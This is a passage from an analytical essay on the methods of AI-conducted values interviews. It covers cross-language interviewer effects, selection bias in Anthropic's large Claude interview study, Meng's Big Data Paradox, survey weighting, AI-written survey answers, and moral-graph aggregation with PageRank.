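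Material well-being ranked first in South Korea, where only 19% of people mentioned it, and second in Spain, where 42% did. The South Korean result attracted attention because it seems to show that Koreans care most about money, but South Koreans also named fewer topics. Sixty-two percent of them named only one, compared with 59% of Japanese respondents and 24% of Spaniards. Silver and colleagues therefore emphasise each topic's rank within a country as well as its percentage.

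Ranks solve only part of the problem. In an invented population of 100 people, 45 think first of money and then family, 35 of family and then friends, and 20 of health and then family. Money leads family by 45 to 35 if everyone names one topic, but family leads money by 100 to 45 if everyone names two. Two countries with identical values could have different top answers only because people in one of them talk longer. Comparing only the first topic each person mentions would be fairer, but it would leave out the topics they think of second.

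The length of answers also depended on how people took part. According to the Pew Research Center's methods appendix, Americans typed their answers online and wrote 31 words on average. Everyone else answered by phone, averaging 18 words in Australia and New Zealand and eight in Britain. The American question was also longer, and asked people to take a moment to reflect and to say what kept them going and why. But 23% of Americans gave no usable answer, compared with 1% of Spaniards.

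These differences make it harder to interpret the finding that 15% of Americans mentioned religion, compared with no more than 5% of people anywhere else. The phrase "what keeps you going" may prompt people to mention God. But Americans were as likely as Spaniards to name only one topic, so longer answers alone probably don't explain a gap this large. Americans who attend services more often were also much more likely to mention religion, as we would expect if the answers reflect their lives. The gap is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

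### What counts as material well-being

The rankings also depend on how the coders defined each topic. In the Pew Research Center's codebook, material well-being includes wealth and luxury, but also home, safety, stability, "food on the table" and living a simple life. A Korean who wanted a mansion and one who wanted a quiet home would both count towards the topic that came first. Complaints count as well, so "I don't have enough money" gets the same code as "I have enough money". This is reasonable for finding out what is on people's minds, but someone who is short of money doesn't necessarily value it.

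The codebook groups money and safety under material well-being but divides relationships into three categories: family and children, romantic partners, and friends and community. Combining these three could only raise relationships in the rankings, and splitting material well-being into money and safety could only lower it. Some answers fit no specific category. The codebook excludes a "peaceful life" from material well-being, and it counts an answer as generally positive if it contains only a phrase like "living in the moment". If speakers of one language commonly describe a good life with such phrases, the rankings will understate what they care about.

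Pew took more care with this than most studies do. Professional translators coded 11,025 answers in the 11 original languages. They also translated a tenth of the answers into English so that Pew's researchers could code them too and compare the results. Agreement reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70. The researchers had built the codebook from English answers and machine translations, and they revised it after reading the translators' notes. But when translators repeatedly disagreed with them on a category, the translators received new instructions and recoded their answers. The agreement therefore shows that translators learned to apply Pew's categories consistently, but not that speakers of those 11 languages would have chosen the same categories.

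An AI interviewer could fix some of this. It could ask a South Korean who says only "money" what else matters and what the money is for. It could also keep asking until every respondent has named three things. That would work only if the interviewer behaved the same way in Korean and Spanish.

### An interviewer that changes with the language

There is evidence that a model's manner varies with language. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) analysed 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. The conversations covered the 20 most common languages on Claude's site and three models: Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Claude labelled which of 339 values its replies expressed. The researchers reduced these to four scales and controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

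| Scale | One end strongest in | Other end strongest in |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Deference: Arabic | Caution: English |
| Warmth or rigour | Warmth: Hindi and Arabic | Rigour: English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Depth: English | Brevity: Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Candour: Dutch | Execution: Indonesian |

In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more likely to affirm people's ideas and to joke. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 also differed by an average of 0.38 standard deviations on the scale from deference to caution.

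Anthropic says the differences between models are small compared with the variation between conversations, and the four scales capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, so one Claude model was judging others. Anthropic tested for language bias in the labelling but could not rule it out. For example, Claude might read ordinary Hindi politeness as warmth.

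The conversations weren't interviews either, and an interviewer with strict instructions may vary less. But even a small difference in its behavior between languages would be a differential error in a comparison of countries. Suppose Claude interviews parents in Hindi and in Russian about homework. When a Hindi-speaking parent mentions staying close to her son, Claude warmly agrees, and she says more. When a Russian-speaking parent says the same, Claude asks why she thinks closeness helps, and she backs off and talks about discipline instead. The results would suggest that Indian parents value closeness and Russian parents value discipline. Because every Indian parent had the warmer interviewer, the interviewer's effect would be *confounded* with any national difference, and nobody could tell them apart.

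Researchers can separate the two in several ways, each with a weakness:

- They can randomly assign bilingual people to one language or the other. If 60% of those interviewed in Hindi and 50% of those interviewed in English get a card about closeness, the language of the interview accounts for the ten points. But bilingual people are often better educated than their neighbours, and speaking Hindi may remind them of home whatever the interviewer does.
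- They can have actors give the same scripted answers in both languages and compare the follow-up questions. This isolates the interviewer but leaves out real participants.
- They can compare countries that share a language, such as Spain and Colombia. The interviewer may still behave differently if it picks up where the person lives.

The second needs few enough resources that researchers can do it before any cross-national study. They should also use the same model throughout, because changing it partway would add another confounder.

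### Translating before coding

Most studies that use AI to code interviews avoid some of these problems by translating everything into English first, so that one coder can apply the same instructions to every transcript. But the coder then relies on the translator's interpretation of what people meant. For example, a Chinese speaker may praise someone as *xiaoshun*, which roughly means devoted and obedient to one's parents. A translator might render this as "a good daughter", which a coder could classify as caring, tradition or not upsetting others.

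For the interviews from China that Kostina and colleagues used, software transcribed the Chinese recordings, expert translators put them into English, and the translations were then recorded and transcribed. The models read only the English, so it is unknown whether translation contributed to the models' excess of security. Coding a sample in both the original and translation, as Pew did with its human coders, would show whether it did.

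Questionnaires have the advantage that researchers can check the translation before anyone answers. Native speakers translated Schwartz's 57 descriptions, had them translated back into English, and revised them until Schwartz approved, even for Faroese, the language of about 50,000 islanders. An AI interviewer writes its follow-up questions during the interview, so researchers can check the wording only afterwards, on a sample. They also need to know which language people used. Gheyi and colleagues let participants choose but did not record the choice, and had to infer it from the summaries, 65 of which were in Portuguese and one in English.

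There is even less evidence on languages with little written text. Anthropic suspects that uneven training data may explain some of its results, because training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with abundant text. But the study covered only the 20 most common languages on Anthropic's site, out of roughly 7,000 worldwide. Good results in Portuguese are weak evidence that an interview in Quechua would be reliable, since the model may misunderstand answers as well as change its manner.

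A model may also fill gaps with assumptions about a nationality. In *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism* (2023), Benkler, Friedman and colleagues had a 2022 OpenAI model answer questions in English as people from eight countries. Its answers were too traditional and too alike, and furthest from the real survey answers for Japan. That model is now obsolete, but its error was the opposite of the one found in studies by Yun and colleagues and by Ashwin and colleagues, where Claude and GPT-3.5 underestimated tradition. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction for how models estimate tradition.

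### Universal, local, or something in between

Behind these technical problems is an older disagreement about whether people in different cultures have the same kinds of values at all.

Schwartz holds that the structure of values is universal and only the weights differ, because every society has to deal with the same human needs. The main evidence is the circle of values. When Schwartz and Cieciuch combined data from all 49 groups, the 19 values fell around it in exactly the predicted order. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also found that the questionnaire consistently measured all 19 values among 9,590 people in China.

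This is impressive, but respondents could not add values missing from the theory. The predicted structure for achievement and power also fitted worst in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Arabs in Israel, and generally better in more developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch speculate that people facing scarcity have less use for fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest. A critic could reply that these distinctions come from places where people have enough.

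The opposite view is that a value makes sense only within its own culture. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz argued in the 1970s that the same movement of an eyelid is a twitch or a wink depending on a code that people share. Similarly, a daughter who sends half her wages home may be acting out of love, duty or fear of gossip, and only someone who knows the village can tell. This is a good argument against coding a transcript by its keywords, but a weaker one against all comparison, because people do learn to understand cultures they did not grow up in. Geertz himself spent much of his career explaining Bali and Morocco to American readers.

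Several views fall in between. The philosopher Michael Walzer recalled watching marchers in Prague in 1989 carrying signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". Foreigners immediately understood what the marchers meant, although the same people might have disagreed about how to run a health service. Walzer argues that people share a "thin" morality embedded in many "thick" local ones. Schwartz is less universalist in practice than the theory suggests. *Clusters of cultures* quotes Schwartz's rule that researchers should not compare values whose meanings differ across cultures.

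Filial piety, the respect and care that children owe their parents, is not listed separately among Schwartz's 19 values, and researchers have seldom measured it outside Chinese-speaking countries. Yet *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, reports that questionnaires on it reached partial scalar invariance across groups in Italy, Malaysia and the United States, meaning that some of the questions worked alike in each group. This favours a middle view, since people elsewhere could recognise a value that a universal list did not separate out. It also suggests collecting values separately in each culture before looking for the ones they share.

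Values cards suit that approach because they are not drawn from a fixed list, but the participants in the trial by Klingefjord and colleagues were all American, so nobody knows how well the cards work in other countries. Researchers could test this by showing the card "Igniting Curiosity" to readers in Seoul and in Ohio, describing a situation the card does not mention, and asking what someone who lived by the card would notice in it. If the two groups give similar answers, researchers can count it as the same card in both countries. Otherwise, each country needs its own version, and the counts should stay separate.

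## Who is heard when millions are invited

Most of the AI interview studies described so far questioned at most a few thousand people, usually in one country. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview about AI. Within a week, 80,508 people in 159 countries had taken part, in 70 languages. Anthropic published *What 81,000 people want from AI* in March 2026 and believes the study is the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever conducted.

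A large sample can still have poor coverage. Everyone in this sample had opened a Claude account and agreed to talk to Claude, and such people may want different things from AI than other people do.

### What Claude users hoped for and feared

The interviewer asked everyone the same main questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?*, a newsletter article about the study, lists four: what people had last used AI for, what it would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether it had ever taken a step towards that, and what might go wrong. Claude then read the transcripts and classified each person under one main hope and any number of worries.

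| Main hope | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | Leaving routine tasks to AI and doing better work | 18.8% |
| Personal transformation | Growth, well-being, emotional support | 13.7% |
| Life management | Schedules, organisation, less mental load | 13.5% |
| Time freedom | Time for family, friends, hobbies and rest | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | Income and economic security | 9.7% |
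| Societal transformation | Disease, poverty, climate, inequality | 9.4% |
| Entrepreneurship | Starting and growing a business | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | Skills and knowledge | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | Art, games, music, books | 5.6% |

Unreliable answers from AI were the most common worry (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%) and the loss of human autonomy (22%). Participants raised 2.3 worries on average, and about 11% raised none. Most participants (81%) said AI had already taken a step towards their vision.

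Many people began by talking about productivity, but other priorities came up when the interviewer asked what their vision would make possible. Talk of automating emails, for example, led to a wish for more time with family. An office worker in Colombia said that being more efficient had let them "cook with my mother instead of finishing tasks" one Tuesday.

This follow-up resembles asking for the good behind a rule and has a similar weakness. Asking people what productivity is for leads them away from productivity, so those who enjoy good work for its own sake have to resist the question to stay in that category. Anthropic describes the shift but doesn't say how many people made it. Classifying each person's first and last answers separately would give that number. Leaving out the follow-up for a random part of the sample would show how much of the shift the question caused.

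The result also depends on how Anthropic grouped the hopes. It concludes that roughly a third are about making room for life and a quarter are about more fulfilling work, but it includes financial independence in the first group. If financial independence were grouped with work instead, work would lead by 37% to 25%.

Open questions picked up reasons that a list of options would probably have missed. In East Asia, 15% of participants hoped for financial independence, a higher share than in any other region. They often connected it to family duties, such as paying for their parents' retirement.

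### What Anthropic says about the limits

Anthropic originally wrote that 67% of people worldwide view AI positively. The day after publication, it corrected this to 67% of interviewees expressing net positive sentiment, a much narrower claim.

Anthropic points out that the participants were active users who already found AI valuable enough to keep using it. The interview also asked about hopes before worries, which may have encouraged people to focus on the positive, and they may have put less effort into the later questions. According to Hybrid Horizons, 97.6% gave a substantive answer about their hopes and 88.1% about their concerns.

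Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) is more explicit about its limits. The study covered only personal accounts whose owners chose to respond. Claude inferred people's occupations and career stages from passing remarks, and could infer career stage in only about half of the interviews. Because people were not asked directly about many of these things, Anthropic recommends confirming the findings with structured surveys.

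The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* adds that the company running the study also made the interviewer. A reader of the Hybrid Horizons article who had run large studies inside products doubted that the conversation mattered much, because simple open questions had also drawn intensely personal answers. The study had no comparison group to test this.

Participation was very uneven across the world. About 23,000 participants were in North America and 15,000 in Western Europe, together almost half the sample. South Asia, home to about a quarter of the world's people, had about 5,000, and Sub-Saharan Africa had about 2,000. Anthropic's finding that 14% of participants in Central Asia hoped above all to learn comes from fewer than 500 interviews.

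### The same questions for people who don't use AI

In the same weeks, Anthropic ran a more conventional survey, the Anthropic Public Record. The polling company YouGov asked closed questions of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel in November and December 2025. They included people who never use AI. Anthropic (2026) published the results in June.

They chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases came first with 48%, followed by helping people with disabilities with 36%. They also marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them and rated how worried they were. Three of these harms roughly match worries from the interviews:

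| Worry | Claude users who raised it | Americans who marked it on a list |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss (in the interviews, jobs and the economy) | 22% | 64% |
| People losing the ability to think for themselves | 16% | 56% |
| Misinformation | 14% | 52% |

The three worries rank in the same order in both studies, which is reassuring given how differently Anthropic asked about them. The percentages are not comparable, because offering people a list prompts their answers and Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried".

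The format probably explains most of the gap. About 25% of the North American interviewees worried about jobs and the economy, so nationality makes little difference. AI use doesn't explain the gap either, because in the Public Record, 54% of the Americans who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss.

The hopes match less well. Only 9% of the interviewees hoped above all for societal transformation, although health care was the most common subject in that group. But the interviewer asked what AI would do "for you", which invites a personal answer, and each person could have only one main hope. Americans in the Public Record ranked therapy and reducing loneliness lowest. In the interviews, about a fifth of the people who hoped for personal transformation, or about 3% of all participants, wanted support with their mental health.

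The Public Record can estimate how common a hope or fear is among Americans, and Anthropic plans to repeat it to track changes. The interviews can't support such estimates for anyone outside the sample, but they can reveal reasons and hopes that the list left out.

Interviews can also show which thoughts occur together in the same person. Participants who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as average to fear depending on it. Anthropic argues that question order cannot fully explain such links, because their strength ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times the average across five pairs of benefits and harms. But part of that range comes from how common each benefit was. The half of participants who mentioned saving time could be at most twice as likely as average to mention a given harm, while the 16% who mentioned emotional support could be up to about six times as likely.

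The Public Record also shows that 62% of people who never used AI at work worried about losing the ability to think for themselves, compared with 46% of those who used it at work daily. The national figure was 56%, so a survey of daily users alone would have underestimated this worry by 10 points. It would have underestimated worry about job loss by the same amount (54% instead of 64%).

### Why more interviews don't fix this

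The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how such an error depends on who takes part. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives each person in the population two numbers. R is 1 if the person takes part and 0 otherwise. G is the person's answer, here 1 for yes and 0 for no. If f is the fraction of the population that takes part, the average answer among participants is the population average of R · G divided by f. Subtracting the true average of G gives:

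error = Cov(R, G) / f

The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so writing the covariance as a correlation times both standard deviations gives Meng's identity:

error = ρ · √((1 − f) / f) · σ

Here ρ is the correlation between taking part and the answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers. The identity is exact for any sample, however people came to be in it, as long as the recorded answers are true.

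Suppose 80,508 people take part from a population of 100 million that is evenly split on a yes-or-no question. Then f is about 0.0008, the square root is about 35.2 and σ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 35.2 × 0.5, or about 0.09. The study would report about 59% yes when the true figure is 50%. A random sample of only about 32 people would have the same typical error. Yet the usual formula for a sample of 80,508 would give a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point.

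A correlation of 0.005 sounds too small to matter. In this example, however, it means that people who would say yes are 1.43 times as likely to take part as people who would say no. About 95 in every 100,000 of them do, compared with 66. A difference of that size between enthusiasts and sceptics would not be surprising in a study of AI. The same correlation means something different in a smaller or larger population:

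| Population | Error with 80,508 participants | Random sample with the same typical error | How much likelier yes-sayers are to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.8 points | About 3,500 | 1.03 times |
| 10 million | 2.8 points | About 325 | 1.12 times |
| 100 million | 8.8 points | About 32 | 1.43 times |

If the sample were ten times as large and people who would answer yes were still 1.43 times as likely to take part, the result would still be 59%. The margin of error would shrink to about a tenth of a percentage point, so researchers would be even more confident in the wrong answer. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

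Random selection works because it doesn't depend on people's answers. It keeps ρ at around 1/√N, where N is the population size. For 100 million people, that is 0.0001. Meng compares it to tasting soup. If the cook has stirred the pot well, one spoonful is enough, whatever the size of the pot.

Meng's example is the 2016 American presidential election. In a large survey, the correlation between responding and saying one would vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, would be as accurate as those from a random sample of about 400.

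Meng could calculate ρ because the election revealed how people had voted. There is rarely an equivalent record of what people value, so ρ is usually unknown. It also differs from one question to the next, even in the same sample. In the Public Record, the 6% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home were less worried than the general public about every listed harm, but 74% of them wanted the government to be involved in AI, almost the same as the national 71%. A survey of only these heavy users would have been nearly right about support for government involvement but would have underestimated the public's worry about harms.

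### Quotas and weighting

*Quotas* are one of two standard ways pollsters make a sample look more like the population. They decide beforehand how many people of each kind they need and stop recruiting from a group once they have enough. For the Public Record, YouGov set quotas for age, gender, education and ethnicity within each state. The target was about 1,000 people in most states, but only 232 took part in Alaska.

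With *weighting*, researchers count people from under-represented groups more heavily. Suppose half of a town's adults are over 50, but only 20 of the 100 people who agree to an AI interview are. Tradition matters to 70% of the older participants and 40% of the younger ones, so the unweighted result is 46%. To match the town's age mix, researchers count each older participant as 2.5 people and each younger one as 0.625, which raises the result to 55%.

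Weighting makes the results less precise because a few heavily weighted people have a large influence. After weighting, these 100 interviews are about as informative as 64 equally weighted ones. The Public Record's national margin of error is 0.6 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 27,000 people, roughly half the number who took part.

A more serious limit is that the older people who agree to talk to an AI may differ from those who refuse. If tradition matters to 85% of all older people in the town, the true figure for the whole town is 62.5%, and weighting has closed only about half of the gap. Meng shows that a similar identity holds for weighted results, where ρ measures the correlation between participation and answers that remains after weighting. People choose to join online panels like YouGov's. If a correlation of just 0.0005 remained after weighting, the Public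 Record would be off by about 2 points, three times its published margin.

Weighting can make an estimate worse. In the Public Record, better-educated Americans were more worried about job loss. The heaviest AI users were more often college-educated, but less worried. A researcher who interviewed only heavy users would therefore underestimate worry. Giving the graduates among them less weight would probably lower the estimate further, because graduates tend to worry more, and the sample would still leave out the more worried people who use AI less. Weighting also can't correct for a group with no members in the sample, such as people without a Claude account in Anthropic's interviews.

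Weighting also depends on people telling the truth about themselves. In slides from 2022, the Pew Research Center warns that in some subgroups of online samples, a sizeable share of respondents may not belong to the group. Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* describes a Pew study in which 24% of respondents who said they were Hispanic also said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Giving such a group more weight would only increase the influence of the false answers.

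### People without access and people who decline

Anthropic offers its interviewer in personal accounts but not in Claude for Work, so people who use Claude only through an employer's account can't take part. Many others don't use tools like Claude at all. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that in May 2026, 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. The figure was 49% among adults without a job. The Public Record, an online survey, reaches people who avoid AI but misses people who are offline.

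Others get an invitation and ignore it. They are harder to study because they may not differ in age or income from those who accept. Distrust of AI companies is a likely reason they don't respond. Only 15% of Americans in the Public Record trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, and heavy users trusted them more. An interview run by an AI company may therefore miss many of the people who object most strongly to the company.

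Researchers can conclude very little about a population from a sample unless they know something about the people who declined. If one person in five accepts an invitation and 60% of those say yes to a question, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 12% to 92%. To narrow that range, researchers could offer a random selection of the decliners a phone call from a person or a short paper questionnaire, and see whether their answers differ from those of the people who accepted.

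Having a model imagine the missing answers is not a good substitute for collecting them. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) found that simulated respondents estimated American opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith reports that they also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. A simulation of people who refuse to talk to AI would also be hard to check, because researchers have few real answers from them.

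### Answers written by AI

Meng's identity assumes that the recorded answers are the participants' own, which is becoming harder to guarantee. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and recorded when participants typed, pasted text or switched to another tab. They found signs that AI had helped with at least one written answer for fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, two websites where people do such tasks for pay. Most of the earlier estimates they summarise fall between a fifth and a half.

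These cases are only suspected, and the researchers could not tell an answer a chatbot had invented from one it had only polished. Someone writing in a second language may paste in a corrected version of a sincere answer. Simple remedies had mixed results. The researchers found no sign of AI use among 50 Prolific participants they had asked not to use it, though use on Prolific was already low. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced the quality of the answers.

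AI interviews are particularly vulnerable to participants using models to write their answers, because the interviews consist almost entirely of written or spoken answers. Research cited by Xu and Malkin found that models' answers are more positive and less varied than people's, so using them would make participants seem more alike than they are. Model-written answers can also distort estimates of how many people hold a value. If half of all people hold a value, but a model writes a tenth of the answers and expresses that value in 90% of them, the measured share will be 54%.

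A newer risk is software that completes surveys by itself. Xu and Malkin found no such agents among their participants, and the agents they tested from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people. But someone determined to cheat can choose an agent less likely to refuse, or tell one to imitate a person. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that existing detectors easily caught simple uses of AI but did little better than chance against agents playing a consistent character. These agents still left traces in their behaviour. Combining several of these traces improved detection, although an agent with the right instructions could avoid any one of them.

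Screening out bogus respondents can itself bias a sample. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three screening methods on 11,114 Americans who had answered an online survey in November 2024. Removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but no single method worked reliably. Trap questions nearly eliminated indiscriminate agreement from the data. Keeping only people whose names matched a voter file increased the error because it threw out valid answers. Similarly, a filter that rejects suspiciously fluent answers could remove people who rely on AI to write clearly. SSRS's *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help* describes how a survey firm runs a random sample alongside the open one to help identify bad data. For an AI interview, even a few hundred randomly chosen people would give researchers a comparison group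 for the volunteers.

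## How the values of many people are combined

A chatbot can give only one reply to the parent whose son refuses to do his homework, but some values cards are about discipline and others are about curiosity or a happier home. Even if the set of cards were complete and accurate, someone would first have to decide whether to follow the most common card, merge several, rank them, or use different cards in different situations.

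### Counting, clustering and bridging

Suppose 1,000 people vote on two statements about how a chatbot should advise that parent. Their earlier votes divide them into a group of 700 and a group of 300.

| Statement | Agree in the larger group | Agree in the smaller group | Agree overall | Product of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Back the parent's authority" | 95% | 20% | 72.5% | 0.19 |
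| "Ask what the boy enjoys" | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

Counting picks the first statement. Clustering sorts people by how they vote, so it describes the two groups but does not choose between the statements. *Bridging* favours statements that opposed groups both support, so it picks the second.

Polis, the website where participants vote on each other's short statements, measures such support with a score called group-aware consensus:

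GAC(s) = ∏<sub>g</sub> P(agree | g, s)

Here P is the estimated probability that a random member of group g agrees with statement s, and ∏ means that these probabilities are multiplied across all groups. Low agreement in any one group therefore lowers the whole score. This protects a minority only if its votes are distinctive enough for the software to treat it as a group. The score also depends on how many groups the software finds, since 70% agreement in every group gives 0.49 with two groups but 0.24 with four.

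Klingefjord and colleagues object that counting and bridging both favour what most people already accept. They argue that people's values improve as they learn, so only a few people may hold the best value for a situation. Bridging also favours vague principles. One principle from a Polis exercise was to choose the response with "the most good qualities". Nobody would oppose this, but it gives a model almost no guidance. They propose showing people two values and asking which is wiser.

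### The parts of a moral graph

A *moral graph* is a network of values cards in which an arrow records that participants judged one value wiser than another in a given context. Formally, it has five parts, G = (S, C, U, V, E):

- **S, the scenarios:** situations in which it is unclear how a model should behave, such as the message about homework.
- **C, the contexts:** short descriptions of what is morally at stake in a scenario, such as "When advising someone in distress".
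- **U, the users:** the people who take part.
- **V, the values:** their cards, after the software has merged duplicates.
- **E, the edges:** the arrows, each of which points from one card to a wiser one in a particular context.

Researchers supply the scenarios and the participants, and the procedure produces everything else. GPT-4 contributed to each part of that output by writing the contexts, drafting the cards and proposing the arrows.

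A person considers value A wiser than value B in some context if they no longer need B there once they have learned to choose by A. A might clarify what was really important about B, or balance B with something else that matters. For example, participants accepted an arrow from discipline to curiosity because both were meant to give the child a sense of achievement, and curiosity seemed the better way to get there. They did not accept an arrow between curiosity and a healthy family environment, because moving from one to the other would change what a person cared about. Klingefjord and colleagues call this a "shift in focus".

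This definition doesn't require a general theory of morality, because people only have to judge whether one step is an improvement. But it is hard to meet. For example, a father who has learned to spark his son's curiosity may still need discipline the night before an exam, and then curiosity doesn't count as wiser in that context under this definition.

Participants found it difficult to compare cards in this way without any context, so GPT-4 wrote stories to help. It looked for pairs of cards in which one might be a wiser version of the other. For each pair, it wrote down what both values were really about, what the second clarified about the first, and how a person's attention would shift between them. It then wrote a story about someone who used to live by the first card and now lives by the second. Each participant read three stories, chosen because they were close to the participant's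 own card, and said whether the person in each had become wiser.

The software added an arrow to the graph if most people agreed with it. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, the software discarded an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too scattered. It also left out arrows that would create a loop.

### When PageRank and a vote disagree

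To find the winning value in each context, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the method that Google's founders developed in the 1990s to rank web pages. A page ranks highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. In a moral graph, a card ranks highly if people judged it wiser than other highly ranked cards:

PR(v) = b + d · Σ<sub>u→v</sub> PR(u) / L(u)

The sum covers every card u with an arrow to v, and L(u) is the number of arrows leaving u. The constant d is usually 0.85. Every card also receives the same base amount b, which makes the scores add up to 1.

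Suppose there are three cards about homework: "Inspiring Discipline", "Igniting Curiosity" and Ana's invented card, "Finding a Reason to Finish". Forty people judge the move from discipline to curiosity wiser, and 15 judge the move from curiosity to Ana's card wiser. No move leads to discipline, so its score is b, the base score every card gets. Curiosity gets b + 0.85b, or 1.85b. Ana's card gets b + 0.85 × 1.85b, or about 2.57b. The three scores total 5.42b and must add up to 1, so b is about 0.18.

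| Card | Direct votes | PageRank |
|---|---|---|
| Inspiring Discipline | 0 | 0.18 |
| Igniting Curiosity | 40 | 0.34 |
| Finding a Reason to Finish | 15 | 0.47 |

Curiosity gets the most direct votes, but Ana's card ranks first under PageRank because it inherits much of the support for curiosity. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to hiring for an unusual job. A worldwide vote on the candidates would work badly, but asking everyone for the best person they know, and then asking those people the same question, might work well.

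A weakness of this standard form of PageRank is that a few people at the end of a chain can decide the winner. In the example, Ana's card would get the same score if 1,500 people had supported its arrow instead of 15, because that arrow is the only one leading out of the curiosity card. Letting a few people decide is an advantage if they know more than the rest, but the formula doesn't measure whether they do.

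### The graph from 500 Americans

The trial, with 500 participants and three scenarios, produced a graph of 85 cards and 100 arrows. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports many cases in which a Republican and a Democrat supported different values but both judged a third value wiser. Three quarters of the participants said they gained respect for the other participants.

Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle, a path of arrows that leads back to its starting card, and they ignored its arrows when they ranked the values. They see the lack of other cycles as a sign that people can build a coherent graph together. But the procedure had already removed contested arrows, and GPT-4 had chosen the direction of each story. If participants had approved every story they read, the graph would have been as coherent as the directions GPT-4 chose.

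Each arrow is also based on few judgements. Five hundred people each read three stories, which gives 1,500 judgements, or at most 15 per arrow on average. If 12 of 15 people approve an arrow, the true level of support could be anywhere from about 52% to 96%.

After the process, participants saw their own value in the graph between one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise. Eighty-nine percent agreed that their value's position was fair. An appendix to the paper cites the same figure as evidence that people endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, which is a stronger claim, because participants could consider the position fair and still prefer their own value.

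Combining values could lose part of what a person believes, as the case of the participant who called abortion murder shows. Her card, "Religious Adherence", joined a branch of the graph whose winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under that value, ChatGPT should attend to how each person relates to their own faith and to what their conscience tells them. Her card had already left out her claim that other religions are false, and the winning value is even further from that claim.

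A language model identified 60 conversations in which participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in these conversations was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in about 13 of them (22%). As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose to the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in the ranking by direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the method can bring out the values of people with relevant experience without anyone naming the experts beforehand.

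The idea is attractive, but the evidence for it is a single value. The same 60 conversations contained 19 other values, and the paper does not report whether they rose too. Any value that ends up winning is also likely to rise as judgements accumulate. A stronger test would compare all 20 values with those of participants who had no such experience. It would also need other definitions of experience, since women who had considered an abortion and then had the child might favour a different value.

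Of the two groups of 300 people who used Polis for comparison, one replicated an earlier exercise on general rules for a chatbot, and the other discussed the abortion scenario, starting from 25 replies from participants in the values trial. The Polis groups' lower ratings do not show that a moral graph combines values better than Polis, because the interview participants had also spent several minutes answering a chatbot's questions about what mattered to them. Researchers could separate the effect of the interview from that of the moral graph by interviewing everyone and then randomly assigning them to judge stories or vote on statements.

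### Cards that suit every scenario

Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the cards apply beyond the scenario they came from. Participants saw cards from their own scenario mixed with cards from the other two, and selected the ones they thought would be wise to apply in their own scenario. They selected cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the other two 38.3% of the time.

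The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. It could equally mean that the cards are too general to distinguish between situations. A value that suits a pregnant teenager, a parent and a question about rioters' weapons equally well may give little guidance on any of them. Moats and Ganguly (2025) raise the same worry in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, their review of ten OpenAI-funded projects, including this one. They observe that Republicans and Democrats may agree that the wisdom of elders is important, but that it is unclear how a language model should use this in everyday tasks.

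The way the software chose cards may also explain the result. According to a footnote in the paper, it started from 24 popular or recent cards and showed each participant the six closest to their own. Cards from other scenarios therefore appeared only if they resembled something the participant had already said, which would remove much of the difference the test was meant to detect. Including a few randomly chosen cards would help check this. If people also selected those 38% of the time, the cards would probably be too general. If they rarely selected them, the cards would be specific, and the original result would reflect how the software chose cards more than it reflected people's values.

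### Persuasive stories and long chains

Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the stories depend on GPT-4's biases and that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. They defend the format by comparing it to deliberation, where people also hear reasons before they decide. But in a deliberation someone usually argues the other side, while each of these stories has a narrator who has already changed their mind and is glad they did.

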